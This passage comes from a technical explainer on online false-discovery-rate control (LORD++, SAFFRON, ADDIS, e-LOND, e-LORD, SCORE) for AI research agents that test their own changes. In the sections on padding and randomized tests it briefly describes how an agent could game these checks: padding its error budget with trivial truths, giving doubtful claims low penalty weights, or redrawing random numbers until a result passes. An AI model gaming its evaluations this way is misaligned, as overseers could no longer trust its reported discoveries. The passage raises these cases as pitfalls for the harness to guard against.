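(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_t) / max(R(t), 1) ≤ α.

The sum of the levels is a cautious estimate of the number of false discoveries, because a useless change tested at level α_t passes with probability at most α_t. Dividing this sum by the number of discoveries estimates the share of discoveries that are false, and the rule keeps this estimate at or below the target. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses a similar estimate for a batch of tests.

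The inequality explains the size of the rewards. Each new discovery raises the denominator by one, which allows the sum of the levels to grow by another α. The first discovery is the exception, since max(R, 1) equals 1 both before and after it. The initial wealth and the first reward therefore have to share a single α. (Two later rules, SAFFRON and ADDIS, use sharper estimates of the false share to allow higher levels.)

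The next table compares the rules in a run with one discovery every 35 tests, about the same rate as the longer autoresearch run. It uses the default spending sequence, a target of 0.05 and, for LORD++, an initial wealth of 0.025. The last column shows how much data the test needs to detect a given effect 80% of the time, relative to a one-sided test at 0.05.

| Rule | Position in the run | Test level | Data needed |
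|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-spending | Test 718 | 0.0000027 | 4.7 times |
| LOND | Test 718 | 0.000057 | 3.6 times |
| LORD++ | Test 718, midway between discoveries | 0.00029 | 3.0 times |
| LORD++ | Test 701, just after a discovery | 0.0029 | 2.1 times |

Midway between discoveries, the LORD++ level is about 100 times the alpha-spending level. The two methods differ much less in how much data they need, because p-values for real effects fall quickly with a modest increase in sample size. LORD++ still needs three times as much data as a single uncorrected test, so an agent that measures every change with the same short training run will miss many small improvements.

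In the simulations by Robertson and colleagues, LORD++ found many more real effects than alpha-spending unless almost none of the tested effects were real. It always found fewer than Benjamini-Hochberg, which uses all the p-values at once. Chen and Arias-Castro had proved that, for a broad class of normal models, this gap disappears in very long runs.

### A five-test example

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* traces LORD 2 through five proposed changes to its wine classifier, with p-values made up for illustration. The target is 0.05, the initial wealth w₀ is 0.005 and the reward b₀ is 0.045. The first two terms of the spending sequence are γ(1) = 0.0535 and γ(2) = 0.0116. The last column of the table shows the levels under LORD++.

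| Test | Change | p-value | LORD 2 level | Result | LORD++ level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New kernel settings | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Discovery | 0.00027 |
| 2 | Feature scaling | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | Failure | 0.00247 |
| 3 | Regularization | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Discovery | 0.00057 |
| 4 | Polynomial kernel | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | Failure | 0.00316 |
| 5 | Feature selection | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | Failure | 0.00099 |

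There are no discoveries before the first test, so only the initial wealth counts:

α₁ = 0.005 × 0.0535 = 0.00027.

The p-value of 0.00009 is below this level, so the first change is a discovery. The second level includes the first instalment of its reward:

α₂ = 0.005 × 0.0116 + 0.045 × 0.0535 = 0.00006 + 0.00241 = 0.00247.

The second change has a p-value of about 0.048, which would pass a single test at 0.05 but is almost 20 times the level of 0.00247 that the pipeline had already set. The pipeline therefore does not accept the change. If it could raise a level after the p-value is known, any change could pass.

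The 5% target would have allowed a higher level here, since one discovery permits the levels to add up to 0.05. But a level of 0.048 would have used nearly all of that, leaving less than 0.002 for all later tests until the next discovery. The spending sequence prevents this by saving most of each reward for later. Even if the designer had known there would be only five tests and rescaled the sequence to match, the second level would have been 0.027, still below this p-value. Benjamini-Hochberg, applied to all five tests together, also turns down the change, because its p-value ranks third and the threshold for that rank is 0.03.

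The level drops for the third test because most of the reward's first instalment went to the second test. The third p-value is still low enough to pass, and the new reward raises the fourth level to 0.0029. After five tests, the LORD 2 levels add up to 0.0071. Dividing by the two discoveries gives an estimated share of false discoveries of about 0.4%, far below the 5% target because most of the budget is still unspent.

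### When the FDR guarantee holds

The LORD inequality alone does not guarantee control of the FDR. Ramdas and colleagues proved that it controls the marginal FDR under the same condition as alpha-investing, which is that each p-value is valid given the earlier decisions. For the FDR at any fixed time, their theorem has two stronger conditions:

- The p-values of the useless changes must be independent of one another and of the p-values of the real improvements.
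- The levels must be monotone, meaning that an extra discovery early in the run never lowers a later level.

LORD 2 and LORD++ are monotone because each discovery can only add to later levels. LORD 3 is not always monotone, because each discovery resets later levels based on the current wealth, which may be lower than at the previous discovery.

The proof uses both conditions to handle the problem Foster and Stine faced. A false discovery at test t adds 1/R to the final false share, and R depends on later tests. If the p-values are independent, a false discovery at test t does not affect later p-values. If the levels are also monotone, it can only make later discoveries more likely, so R is never smaller than it would have been without it. The proof can then replace each false discovery with its level, so the FDR is at most the expected value of the LORD inequality's left-hand side, which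 never exceeds α.

The results assembled so far are:

| Rule | What it controls | Condition on the p-values of useless changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-spending | FWER | Valid, with any dependence |
| Alpha-investing and its generalized version | Marginal FDR | Valid given all earlier decisions |
| LOND | FDR and marginal FDR | Valid given the number of earlier discoveries |
| LORD, 2015 version | Marginal FDR, and FDR at each discovery | Valid given the time of the last discovery |
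| LORD 2 and LORD++ | Marginal FDR | Valid given all earlier decisions |
| LORD 2 and LORD++ | FDR at any fixed time | Independent of one another and of all other p-values |

Independence is hard for a research agent to satisfy, even with fresh data for every test. Javanmard and Montanari point out that p-values can become dependent just because earlier results influence which hypothesis is tested next. If a false discovery leads an agent to spend the next week testing useless variants, its later p-values depend on that discovery.

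This can push the FDR above its target. Suppose an agent alternates between real improvements, which it always detects, and useless changes. Once a useless change passes, the agent tests only useless variants of it. It uses LORD++ with an initial wealth of 0.025 and a sequence that splits each reward equally between the next two tests. Each useless change is then tested at a level of 0.025 until the first false discovery. If that comes after k real discoveries, at least 1/(k + 1) of the run's discoveries are false. Averaged over runs of 200 tests, the FDR is at least 7%, although the target is 5%. The marginal FDR is below 3%, because most discoveries come from the runs that go longest without a false one.

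*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* gives each hypothesis its own held-out data and treats this as enough for the FDR theorem. Separate data make each p-value valid given the past, which is enough for the marginal FDR, but as the example shows, they do not make the p-value independent of what the agent decides to test later.

LOND avoids this problem because its proof uses only the number of discoveries up to and including test t, so nothing the agent does afterwards can raise the bound. An agent that follows up its own findings on fresh data can therefore use LOND and keep the FDR guarantee, or use the higher levels of LORD++ and rely on the marginal FDR. *e-GAI* (2025) reports that Fisher extended the FDR guarantee of LORD++ in 2024 to a form of positive dependence, in which, roughly, a low p-value for a useless change tends to come with low p-values elsewhere.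 When an agent follows up a false discovery and finds nothing, the low p-value is instead followed by high ones.

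## Keeping the budget alive when most ideas fail

Under the LORD rules, each discovery adds to the error budget for later tests, so the rules work best for an agent whose ideas keep succeeding. But an agent can go hundreds of tests without a success, especially after it has used up the obvious improvements.

### How far the threshold falls

Until the first discovery, LORD's level for test t is w₀ × γ(t), the starting wealth times a term of the spending sequence. R-universe's *Advanced usage of onlineFDR*, a guide to a software package for these methods, gives a default starting wealth of one tenth of the target, which is 0.005 for a target of 5%. With the standard sequence, the level of test 1,000 is

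0.005 × 0.0772 × log(1,000) / (1,000 × e^√(log 1,000)) = 0.00000019,

or about 2 in 10 million. At the pace of the two-day autoresearch run, an agent would get there in less than three days.

The next table shows what this means for a one-sided test with normally distributed noise. The third column gives the data needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given effect, relative to a single test at 0.05. The last column gives the effect a test can detect 80% of the time if the amount of data stays the same.

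| Test, with no discoveries so far | Level | Data needed | Detectable effect, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single test at 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.00027 | 3.0 times | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 4.0 times | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.000002 | 4.8 times | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000002 | 5.7 times | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.00000002 | 6.5 times | 6.4 |

Suppose the evaluation set has 1,000 questions, and the old and new versions differ on a fifth of them. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about 1.4 points. A single test at 0.05 would usually detect a gain of 3.5 points, but the gain would have to be about 8.4 points for the 1,000th test to detect it as reliably. The 1,000th test would detect a 3.5-point gain only about 0.5% of the time.

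The data requirement grows slowly after the first hundred tests, so an agent that can collect five or six times as much data per test can keep testing for a long time. One discovery also reverses most of the decline in the significance level, raising it to about 0.0024 for the next test.

### Alpha-death and piggybacking

Ramdas and colleagues use the term "alpha-death" for when alpha-wealth falls practically to zero and testing ends permanently. Under alpha-investing, a few failed tests at high levels are enough to cause this. LORD with the standard sequence still has most of its starting wealth after 1,000 failures, but its levels are so low that an agent with a fixed amount of data per test is affected in much the same way.

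The opposite problem is piggybacking, where a run of early successes allows careless testing later. Suppose an agent makes 500 real discoveries in a row under LORD++ and then tests 1,000 useless ideas. With the standard sequence, it can expect about 1.9 false discoveries and has about an 85% chance of at least one. Without the early successes, the expected number would be about 0.0015. Over the whole run, only 0.4% of the discoveries are false, which is still far below the 5% target.

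### Letting old results fade

To deal with both problems, Ramdas and colleagues proposed an error rate that gives less weight to older discoveries. In the decaying-memory FDR, a discovery made n tests ago counts as δⁿ of a discovery, where δ is slightly below 1:

mem-FDR = E[V_δ / max(R_δ, 1)].

V_δ is the discounted number of false discoveries, and R_δ is the discounted number of all discoveries. With δ = 0.99, a discovery from 100 tests ago counts as 0.37 of a discovery, and one from 500 tests ago counts as less than 0.01.

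The matching version of LORD++ shrinks old rewards in the same way. In the example above, this reduces the expected number of false discoveries among the useless ideas from 1.9 to about 0.2. Ramdas and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests in which most effects were real, followed by 1,000 in which few were. Under LORD++, the decaying-memory FDR rose sharply after the change. Under the matching version with δ = 0.99, it rose much less, but the procedure lost some power in the second half.

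Fading rewards make alpha-death more likely, however, because the agent loses wealth even when it isn't testing. The same paper's remedy is to stop testing when wealth gets too low, wait until R_δ is close to zero, and then restart with the original wealth. In a simulation where 1% of the effects were real, the rule without restarts found nothing more once its wealth was gone, while the rule with restarts eventually made new discoveries. With the paper's settings, the wait after a single discovery is about 230 steps. A software agent can skip 230 idle steps instantly, so the designer should measure the wait in hours or computing time.

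Restarting gives up the lifetime guarantee, since every restart opens a new account with its own permitted errors. A fixed level shows the trade clearly. If an agent tests everything at

α × (1 − δ) = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005,

the discounted number of false discoveries averages at most 0.0005 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.05. This controls the decaying-memory FDR at 5% forever, with no wealth to run out and whatever the dependence between tests. Each test needs only 2.8 times the data of a single test at 0.05. But 10,000 useless ideas would produce about five false discoveries, and the agent might have no real ones to set against them.

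A decaying memory makes sense for findings that go out of date or that the pipeline will recheck anyway. It is a poor fit for an agent that keeps every accepted change in its code, because a useless change from 500 tests ago is still there when it no longer counts toward the error rate.

### SAFFRON

Another approach is to waste less of the budget. LORD++ counts the level of every test towards the estimated number of false discoveries, although a test of a real improvement cannot produce one. Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2019), in *SAFFRON*, replaced this with an estimate based on the p-values themselves. The rule keeps

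(sum of α_j / (1 − λ) over tests with p_j > λ) / max(R, 1) ≤ α,

where λ is a cut-off, usually 0.5. A test with a p-value above 0.5 therefore counts as twice its level, and any other test counts as nothing. If a change has exactly no effect, its p-value is above 0.5 half the time, so on average it counts as its level. A real improvement rarely has such a high p-value, so it costs almost nothing.

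The level of test t is the smaller of λ and

(1 − λ) × [w₀ × γ(N₀ + 1) + (α − w₀) × γ(N₁ + 1) + α × (γ(N₂ + 1) + γ(N₃ + 1) + …)].

Here N₀ is the number of p-values above λ since the start of the run, N₁ is the number since the first discovery, and so on. LORD++ has the same form, but its counts include every test. Under SAFFRON the levels fall only after p-values above λ, but the factor 1 − λ halves the starting wealth and every reward.

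In the paper's simulations of 1,000 tests, real effects averaged two or three standard errors, and SAFFRON's advantage over LORD and alpha-investing grew with the share of tests that had real effects. In a second set of simulations, with a different distribution of p-values, the three methods performed about equally when few tests had real effects.

### ADDIS

Many of an agent's changes make the program worse. The null hypothesis of no improvement is true for these changes, and their p-values tend to be close to 1. SAFFRON handles them badly. If a change lowers the true score by one standard error, its p-value is above 0.5 about 84% of the time. On average, SAFFRON counts the test of such a change as 1.7 times the test's level, even though the change is less likely to pass by luck than one with no effect.

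Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *ADDIS*, solved this by discarding very large p-values. Their rule has a second cut-off, τ, and keeps

(sum of α_j / (τ − λ) over tests with λ < p_j ≤ τ) / max(R, 1) ≤ α.

With the default values of λ = 0.25 and τ = 0.5, a test counts as four times its level if its p-value is between 0.25 and 0.5, and as zero otherwise. The harmful change's p-value falls in that range only 11% of the time, so the test counts as 0.45 times its level on average. The formula for the test levels is the same as SAFFRON's, except that τ − λ replaces 1 − λ and the N's count only p-values between λ and τ.

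Tian and Ramdas simulated 1,000 tests in which the real effects were three or four standard errors in size. When the useless changes were harmful, ADDIS found more of the real effects than SAFFRON, LORD++, LOND or alpha-investing, and its advantage grew with the harm. When the useless changes had exactly no effect, ADDIS did about as well as SAFFRON. In one case they report, harmful changes caused SAFFRON to find fewer real effects than LORD++. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) later combined ADDIS with a decaying memory.

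ADDIS requires more than ordinary valid p-values. When a useless change has a p-value at or below τ, dividing that p-value by τ must give another valid p-value. Small tests can fail this condition. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a useless change flips the outcome on four questions. The p-value is 1/16 if all four flips are improvements, 5/16 if three are, and above 0.5 otherwise. ADDIS keeps only the first two values, and 1/16 makes up one in five of those it keeps. Dividing 1/16 by 0.5 gives 0.125, which should occur at most 12.5% of the time but occurs 20% of the time. The discrepancy is small when there are many flips.

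### When the newer rules beat LORD

Which method finds the most improvements depends mostly on the share of ideas that work. Robertson and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests in which the changes that didn't work were slightly harmful. SAFFRON had more power than LORD++ when more than about 5% of the changes worked, and ADDIS had more power than SAFFRON unless nearly all of them worked. When more than 20% worked, ADDIS also found more of them than Benjamini-Hochberg, a batch method.

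Under both rules, an agent that keeps finding nothing still ends up with very small test levels. The next table gives the approximate level of test 1,000 after 999 failures, with a starting wealth of 0.005 and each rule's usual sequence.

| Rule | If useless changes have no effect | If they lower the score by one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| LORD++ | 1.9 in 10 million | 1.9 in 10 million |
| SAFFRON | 0.5 in 10 million | 0.2 in 10 million |
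| ADDIS | 0.8 in 10 million | 2.8 in 10 million |

Testing at any of these significance levels requires 5.5 to 6.5 times as much data as a single test at 0.05, so switching between rules makes little difference during a long run without discoveries.

SAFFRON is also less robust when results are correlated. When Robertson and Wason simulated 1,000 tests with correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 between them, SAFFRON's FDR reached about 8% against a target of 5%, while LORD++ stayed below the target. SAFFRON treats a low p-value as a sign of a real effect, and when results are correlated, many useless changes can have low p-values at the same time.

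Results on real data depend heavily on the settings. Robertson and Wason applied the rules to 172,328 tests of whether the effects of genes on mice differ by sex. Few of the effects seem to differ. SAFFRON made 760 discoveries and LORD++ made 1,193. When Robertson and colleagues repeated the analysis, SAFFRON made 1,705. The most likely reason is that they used a spending sequence that shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/t^1.6 instead of 1/t². Nobody knows which of these discoveries are real, so a higher count doesn't prove that a method is better.

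All three rules need many tests to be worthwhile. Robertson and colleagues applied them to the seven treatments in the STAMPEDE trial, with a target of 5% and a planned maximum of 20 treatments. SAFFRON accepted two treatments, ADDIS one and LORD++ none, while plain Bonferroni accepted one.

For an agent, ADDIS is a good choice if at least one idea in 20 works, many of the failures are harmful, and each test has its own data. LORD++ is safer if successes are rarer or results are correlated.

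### Sequence, order and weights

The designer can choose a steeper spending sequence, which gives more of the budget to the first tests after each discovery. This helps if successes come in clusters. With a starting wealth of 0.005, a sequence proportional to 1/t^1.6 gives LORD's first test a level of 0.0022, eight times what the standard sequence gives. By test 1,000, the level is a fifth of the standard one.

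If the maximum number of tests is known, the sequence can instead divide the wealth evenly among them. With 1,000 tests, each gets a level of 0.000005 before the first discovery, and the last test needs 4.5 times as much data rather than 5.7 times. If the maximum later changes, Robertson and Wason suggest choosing new terms for the remaining tests that add up to what the earlier terms left over. They also found that LOND with equal shares does best when a run has fewer than 100 tests and few ideas work.

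The agent can choose the order of its tests. A test with enough data to detect a certain effect 80% of the time if it comes first would, if no earlier test had made a discovery, detect it 58% of the time in tenth place, 38% in hundredth and 22% in thousandth. An early discovery also raises the significance levels of all later tests. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations by Javanmard and Montanari in which testing the most likely effects first greatly increased LORD's power, unless real effects were so common that the order hardly mattered. To choose the order, an agent can use earlier decisions, published work or scores on separate development data, but not the evaluation data of ideas it has yet to test.

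Robertson and colleagues point out that a pipeline can sometimes retest a failed idea without new data, by testing the same p-value again later when the significance levels are higher. The decision to retest must depend only on the fact that the idea failed, so the harness has to hide the exact p-value from the agent. This works with LORD++ but not directly with SAFFRON or ADDIS, whose later levels depend on whether the p-value fell above or below their cut-offs.

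Prior weights are a more direct way to favour promising ideas. In the system of Ramdas and colleagues (2017), a weight of w multiplies the test level by w. If the charge for the test stays at the original level α_t, the largest permitted reward for a discovery after the first is

1/w + α − 1.

With a target of 0.05, a weight of 1.02 reduces the reward from 0.05 to about 0.03, and a weight of about 1.05 eliminates it. For the agent to keep the full reward with a weight of 2, the charge has to double. Exaggerating an idea's chances therefore doesn't break the guarantee, but it leaves less of the budget for later tests.

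Sometimes the best way to use good prior information is to give likely real effects low weights. In one of the paper's simulations, where the weights were based on knowledge of which effects were real, giving the real effects weights below 1 worked better. Most of them were strong enough to pass a stricter test, and the lower weights left more wealth for later tests.

### How much data to buy

Stricter levels call for fewer but larger tests. Suppose one unit of data gives a single test at 0.05 an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and that one idea in 100 has an effect of this size. An agent with 1,000 units and a starting wealth of 0.005 could use them in several ways:

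| Plan | Real effects tested | Expected real discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ideas with 1 unit each | 10 | 0.1 |
| 200 ideas with 5 units each | 2 | 1.7 |
| 100 ideas with 10 units each | 1 | 1.0 |
| Screen 800 ideas with 1 unit each on separate data, then test the best 46 with about 4.3 units each | 6.4 | More than 5 |

These figures use LORD's levels with the standard sequence and leave out the rewards for discoveries, which would raise them somewhat. The first plan fails because its tests are far too small for their levels. The last plan does best because screening at 0.05 removes about 95% of the useless ideas before they use any of the error budget. About 14% of the formal tests then test real effects, compared with 1% without screening.

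Robertson and colleagues describe a version of alpha-investing by Cook and colleagues that chooses the amount of data and the test level together. It accounts for the cost of the data and the probability that the idea works, and it controls the marginal FDR.

Some tests also need a large supply of null samples, which are results generated when the null hypothesis is true, such as reruns of unchanged code. If a test compares a result with m null samples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1). Reaching LORD's level at test 1,000 would take more than five million samples. That many training runs would be impractical, although a computer can easily shuffle data that many times.

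*Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (Perets and Mannor, 2026) cites a guideline of about 10,000 null samples per hypothesis when testing 1,000 hypotheses at an FDR of 5%. Its method needs fewer because it works directly with the number of null samples that beat the observed result, instead of turning that number into a p-value and treating it as exact, and because it shares information between related hypotheses. If several similar changes look promising, the estimated chance that the next one is useless goes down.

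Two decision rules use the similarity between hypotheses. The first uses it only to choose which hypotheses to consider, and it provably controls the false discovery rate (FDR) even if the model of similarity is wrong. The second also uses similarity to rank the hypotheses. It makes more discoveries when the model is right, but its FDR can go slightly above the target.

Both rules require a fixed set of hypotheses that the pipeline decides together, so they cannot replace LORD in a continuous run. An agent could use them on a batch of related variants before promoting any. It could also apply the same idea in a continuous run by giving higher prior weights to hypotheses similar to earlier discoveries, since the weights can depend on past decisions.

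### Padding the budget with easy truths

An agent can also earn alpha-wealth for testing doubtful claims by padding, which means testing claims that are obviously true. For example, it might test on 100 datasets whether a model does worse when trained on shuffled labels. Each result is a real discovery and earns 0.05, so the agent's wealth grows to about 5.

After 100 easy discoveries, alpha-investing leaves enough budget for ten tests at a level of one third. If all ten claims are useless, about 3.3 of them will pass. About 3% of the agent's discoveries would then be false, which is still within the 5% target. LORD++ allows fewer false discoveries because it releases the rewards slowly. After the same 100 discoveries, its next test level is about 0.010, compared with 0.00027 at the start of the run, and testing 1,000 useless claims would produce about 0.7 false discoveries.

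A decaying memory gives little protection, because the agent can use easy discoveries to raise the budget again just before each doubtful claim. Prior weights don't help either, since lowering an easy discovery's weight does not reduce its reward.

Keeping separate error budgets for easy checks and new claims helps, because discoveries among the easy checks then can't loosen the thresholds for testing new claims. But each extra budget raises the total number of false discoveries permitted, and the agent can still inflate its discovery count within a budget by testing trivial variants of something it has already found.

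Penalty weights are more precise because, in Ramdas and colleagues' system, a discovery with a lower penalty weight brings a smaller reward. If each easy truth has a weight of 0.01, 100 of them bring the same reward as one ordinary discovery. The agent must not set these weights itself, because it could give a doubtful claim such a low weight that it would hardly count as a false discovery if it were wrong.

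The simplest solution is to keep routine checks out of the family of tests. The harness still records them in the ledger, but they neither use nor add to the error budget, and the guarantee applies only to the new claims. The harness must therefore classify each test before running it. It could treat a claim as routine if it follows from an earlier discovery, or if a separate model assigns it a probability close to 1 beforehand. Some routine claims will get past any such check, so a pipeline should also report how many of its discoveries were surprising.

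## Handling experiments that overlap, depend on one another or stop early

The rules so far assume that an agent finishes one test and records its p-value before starting the next. But real agents run several experiments at once, compare them all with the same baseline, and monitor the scores so they can stop when the answer looks clear.

Stopping an experiment as soon as its result looks significant makes the p-value invalid. If an agent checks a two-sided test at level 0.05 at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, a useless change passes about 19% of the time. With 100 checks, it passes about 37% of the time, and an agent that could collect data forever would always get a significant result eventually. When experiments overlap, the agent must set the level for a new test before it knows how many discoveries the running tests will produce. Experiments that share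 a baseline also have dependent results, while the FDR guarantees described so far for LORD++ and SAFFRON mostly require independence.

A different measure of evidence, the e-value, helps with all of this.

### Evidence as winnings from a bet

An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most one when the null hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or worse, so the gambler cannot expect a profit. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the null hypothesis is false.

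Suppose an agent compares two versions of a program, one question at a time, and looks only at questions that exactly one version gets right. If the new version is no better, each of these questions favours it with probability at most one half. The gambler stakes half of the current money on the new version at even odds. The money grows by a factor of 1.5 when the new version wins and shrinks by a factor of 0.5 when it loses, and the average factor is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. (PACE, the system for revising prompts, also uses a betting test.)

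| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | New | New | Old | New | New | New | New | New | New | New | New |
| Money ($) | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 12.81 | 19.22 | 28.83 |

After 11 questions the e-value is 28.8. A test at level 0.05 rejects the null hypothesis when the e-value reaches 1/0.05 = 20, so this is a discovery. The change in *Regimes* that helped on seven questions and hurt on six would have ended with an e-value of 0.27.

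Staking half the money works well when the improvement is large. If the new version wins only 60% of the questions, a gambler who keeps staking half will eventually lose nearly everything, even though the improvement is real. The best stake would be 20%, which typically takes about 150 questions to turn $1 into $20. The gambler can change the stake after every question, as long as each stake is set before the next result. A poorly chosen stake makes real effects harder to detect, but it doesn't make false discoveries more likely.

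An agent can safely multiply e-values only if each new one is a fair bet given everything that came before, which usually requires new data. For example, an e-value that equals 20 with probability 1/20 and zero otherwise has an expected value of one. Multiplying it by itself gives 400 with probability 1/20 and zero otherwise, for an expected value of 20, so the product is not an e-value. The average of several e-values is always an e-value, however they depend on one another.

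An agent that has only a p-value can convert it to an e-value, commonly with the formula 1/(2√p). This formula turns a p-value of 0.05 into an e-value of just 2.2, and an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of 0.0006. The simpler 1/p does not work because its expected value is infinite when the null hypothesis is true. An e-value e can also be converted to a p-value, since 1/e is always a valid one.

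### Why an e-process allows constant checking

Suppose the gambler quits on reaching $20. A quitting rule that uses only the results so far can't make a fair game profitable, so the expected final amount is still at most $1. If the gambler reached $20 more than 5% of the time, those occasions alone would push the average above $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%, however often the agent checks the results. By the same argument, the chance of ever reaching $1/a is at most a, for any level a.

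A running e-value with this property is called an e-process. Its expected value is at most one at every stopping time, meaning any moment the agent can recognise from the data so far. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, cite a proof that every test allowing this kind of early stopping must come from an e-process, unless another test is never worse and sometimes better.

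The agent can also continue an experiment after a disappointing result. If the e-value is 8 when the planned data run out, the agent can collect more data and multiply the existing e-value by the e-value from the new data.

This freedom weakens the evidence from a given result. If the agent in the example had planned on exactly 11 questions, ten wins would have given a p-value of about 0.006. The e-value of 28.8 is only as strong as a p-value of 0.035.

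### e-LOND

Xu and Ramdas use e-values in a rule called e-LOND. It sets the same levels as LOND,

α_t = α × γ(t) × (R(t − 1) + 1),

where R(t − 1) is the number of earlier discoveries, and it makes a discovery when the e-value e_t is at least 1/α_t.

The proof that this controls the FDR begins like the one for LOND. If test t is of a useless change and produces a discovery, it adds at most 1/(R(t − 1) + 1) to the false share. A discovery also means that α_t × e_t is at least 1. Whether or not there is a discovery, the test therefore adds at most

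α_t × e_t / (R(t − 1) + 1) = α × γ(t) × e_t.

Since e_t has an expected value of at most one, the expected contribution is at most α × γ(t). The expected contributions of all the useless changes add up to at most α.

The number of earlier discoveries cancels before averaging, so e_t can depend on those discoveries in any way. LOND with p-values doesn't allow this, because it needs each p-value to be valid given the number of earlier discoveries. r-LOND uses p-values without that condition, but it usually divides the level for test t by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, which is about 5.2 at test 100 and 7.5 at test 1,000. Xu and Ramdas recommend r-LOND when an agent has only p-values.

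e-LOND has the same weakness as LOND, which is that γ(t) keeps shrinking. Xu and Ramdas use γ(t) = 1/(t(t + 1)) in their simulations. With a 5% target, the first test needs an e-value of 40. If there are no discoveries, test 100 needs

100 × 101 / 0.05 = 202,000.

Under the half-stake bet above, that takes 31 wins in a row. Ten earlier discoveries would lower the threshold to about 18,400. Without any discoveries, using the standard LORD sequence instead, which shrinks more slowly, would lower the threshold to about 48,000.

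Reaching these thresholds takes less data than their size suggests, because a winning bet grows exponentially. Suppose the noise is normal and the agent has tuned its bets to the true effect size. To detect the effect 80% of the time, a p-value test at a level of 1/202,000 needs 4.5 times as much data as a single one-sided test at 0.05. An e-value calculated once, at the end, needs about 5.5 times as much. But an agent that keeps collecting data and stops when the e-value reaches the threshold needs only about four times as much on average. Bets tuned to the wrong effect size need more data.

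Xu and Ramdas also have a randomized version that accepts some e-values below the threshold. An e-value at half the threshold passes half the time. The FDR guarantee still holds, and the rule never makes fewer discoveries than e-LOND at the same levels. In an automated pipeline, the harness should draw the random number, and only once, because an agent that could redraw it could keep trying until the e-value passed.

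### A new idea still needs fresh data

Xu and Ramdas prove FDR control "under arbitrary dependence", but each e-value must still have an expected value of at most one. That condition fails if the agent picks a hypothesis because the data already favour it, so the agent still cannot reuse data freely.

Suppose an agent has 20 useless ideas with independent e-values, each equal to 20 with probability 1/20 and zero otherwise. If the agent looks at all of them and formally tests only the idea with the largest e-value, that e-value equals 20 about 64% of the time, so its expected value is about 12.8. e-LOND would treat it as ordinary evidence, because the e-value doesn't record how the agent chose it.

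The rule does allow hypotheses to share data if the agent wrote them down before seeing any of it. Ten changes planned in advance can all be tested on the same 1,000 questions, however strongly their results are correlated. An eleventh change suggested by those results needs to be tested on different questions. Xu and Ramdas treat the reuse of data for adaptively chosen hypotheses as a separate problem with its own literature.

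### Spending the budget with more care

e-LOND decides each test's share of the budget before the run starts. *e-GAI* lets the share depend on earlier results, provided that at every point

α₁ / (R(0) + 1) + α₂ / (R(1) + 1) + … + α_t / (R(t − 1) + 1) ≤ α.

Each charge depends on the number of discoveries at the time of the test, whereas in LORD++ every later discovery reduces all the earlier charges. The paper's main rule, e-LORD, spends a small fraction of the remaining budget on each test. The fraction rises slightly after a failure and falls after a discovery. Because e-LORD's test levels depend on past results more flexibly than e-LOND's, each e-value must be valid given the earlier decisions, a condition that e-LOND does not need.

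The paper's simulated runs had 500 tests each. With its settings and no discoveries, test 100 needs an e-value of about 5,400, compared with 202,000 under e-LOND. But the first test needs 4,000 instead of 40, and test 1,000 would need about 45 million instead of 20 million. To benefit, the designer needs to know roughly how long the run will be.

When the task was to flag unusual half-hours in records of New York taxi passengers, with a target false discovery rate of 10%, e-LORD made 47 discoveries and e-LOND made 33. e-SAFFRON, which uses none of the error budget on tests with fairly large e-values, made 46. For all three, fewer than 9% of the flagged points fell outside the five known events, such as Thanksgiving and a snowstorm. *e-GAI* shows that e-LOND is a special case of e-LORD in which each test's share of the error budget is fixed beforehand, so some of e-LORD's 14 extra discoveries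 may come from a better choice of shares.

The paper shows that any rule satisfying the inequality above controls the FDR if the p-values are valid given the earlier decisions. Under the same condition on the p-values, LORD++ is guaranteed to control only the marginal FDR. An agent that tests every idea on fresh data but lets its findings guide later work can therefore keep the stronger guarantee without using e-values or following LOND's fixed schedule.

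*SCORE* (Kuang, Gang and Xia, 2026) identifies a different source of waste in the e-LOND proof, which replaces a discovery, counted as 1, with α_t × e_t, which may be much larger. Their method returns the excess over 1 to the budget, up to the full amount the test used. At a level of 0.001, the threshold for a discovery is 1,000, and an e-value of 1,001 is enough to return the full amount. Nearly every discovery therefore leaves the budget unchanged, and tests that make no discovery use almost all of it.

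In a stronger version, SCORE+, each new discovery also reduces how much every earlier test counts toward the false discovery limit, as in LORD++. The table shows the number of discoveries in a laboratory screen of 417,026 combinations of chemicals and yeast strains, with a 10% target and e-values converted from p-values.

| Version | LORD type | SAFFRON type |
|---|---|---|
| No refund (e-LORD, e-SAFFRON) | 25,954 | 29,867 |
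| SCORE | 28,808 | 37,748 |
| SCORE+ | 44,210 | 43,624 |

The refund alone added 11% and 26%. SCORE+ added 70% and 46%, but its guarantee holds only if a larger e-value for a useless change never tends to reduce the final number of discoveries. An agent that spends a week testing useless variants of a false discovery violates this condition. For such an agent, the refund alone is the safe choice, and it has no drawback compared with e-LORD.

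### When only neighbouring tests are related

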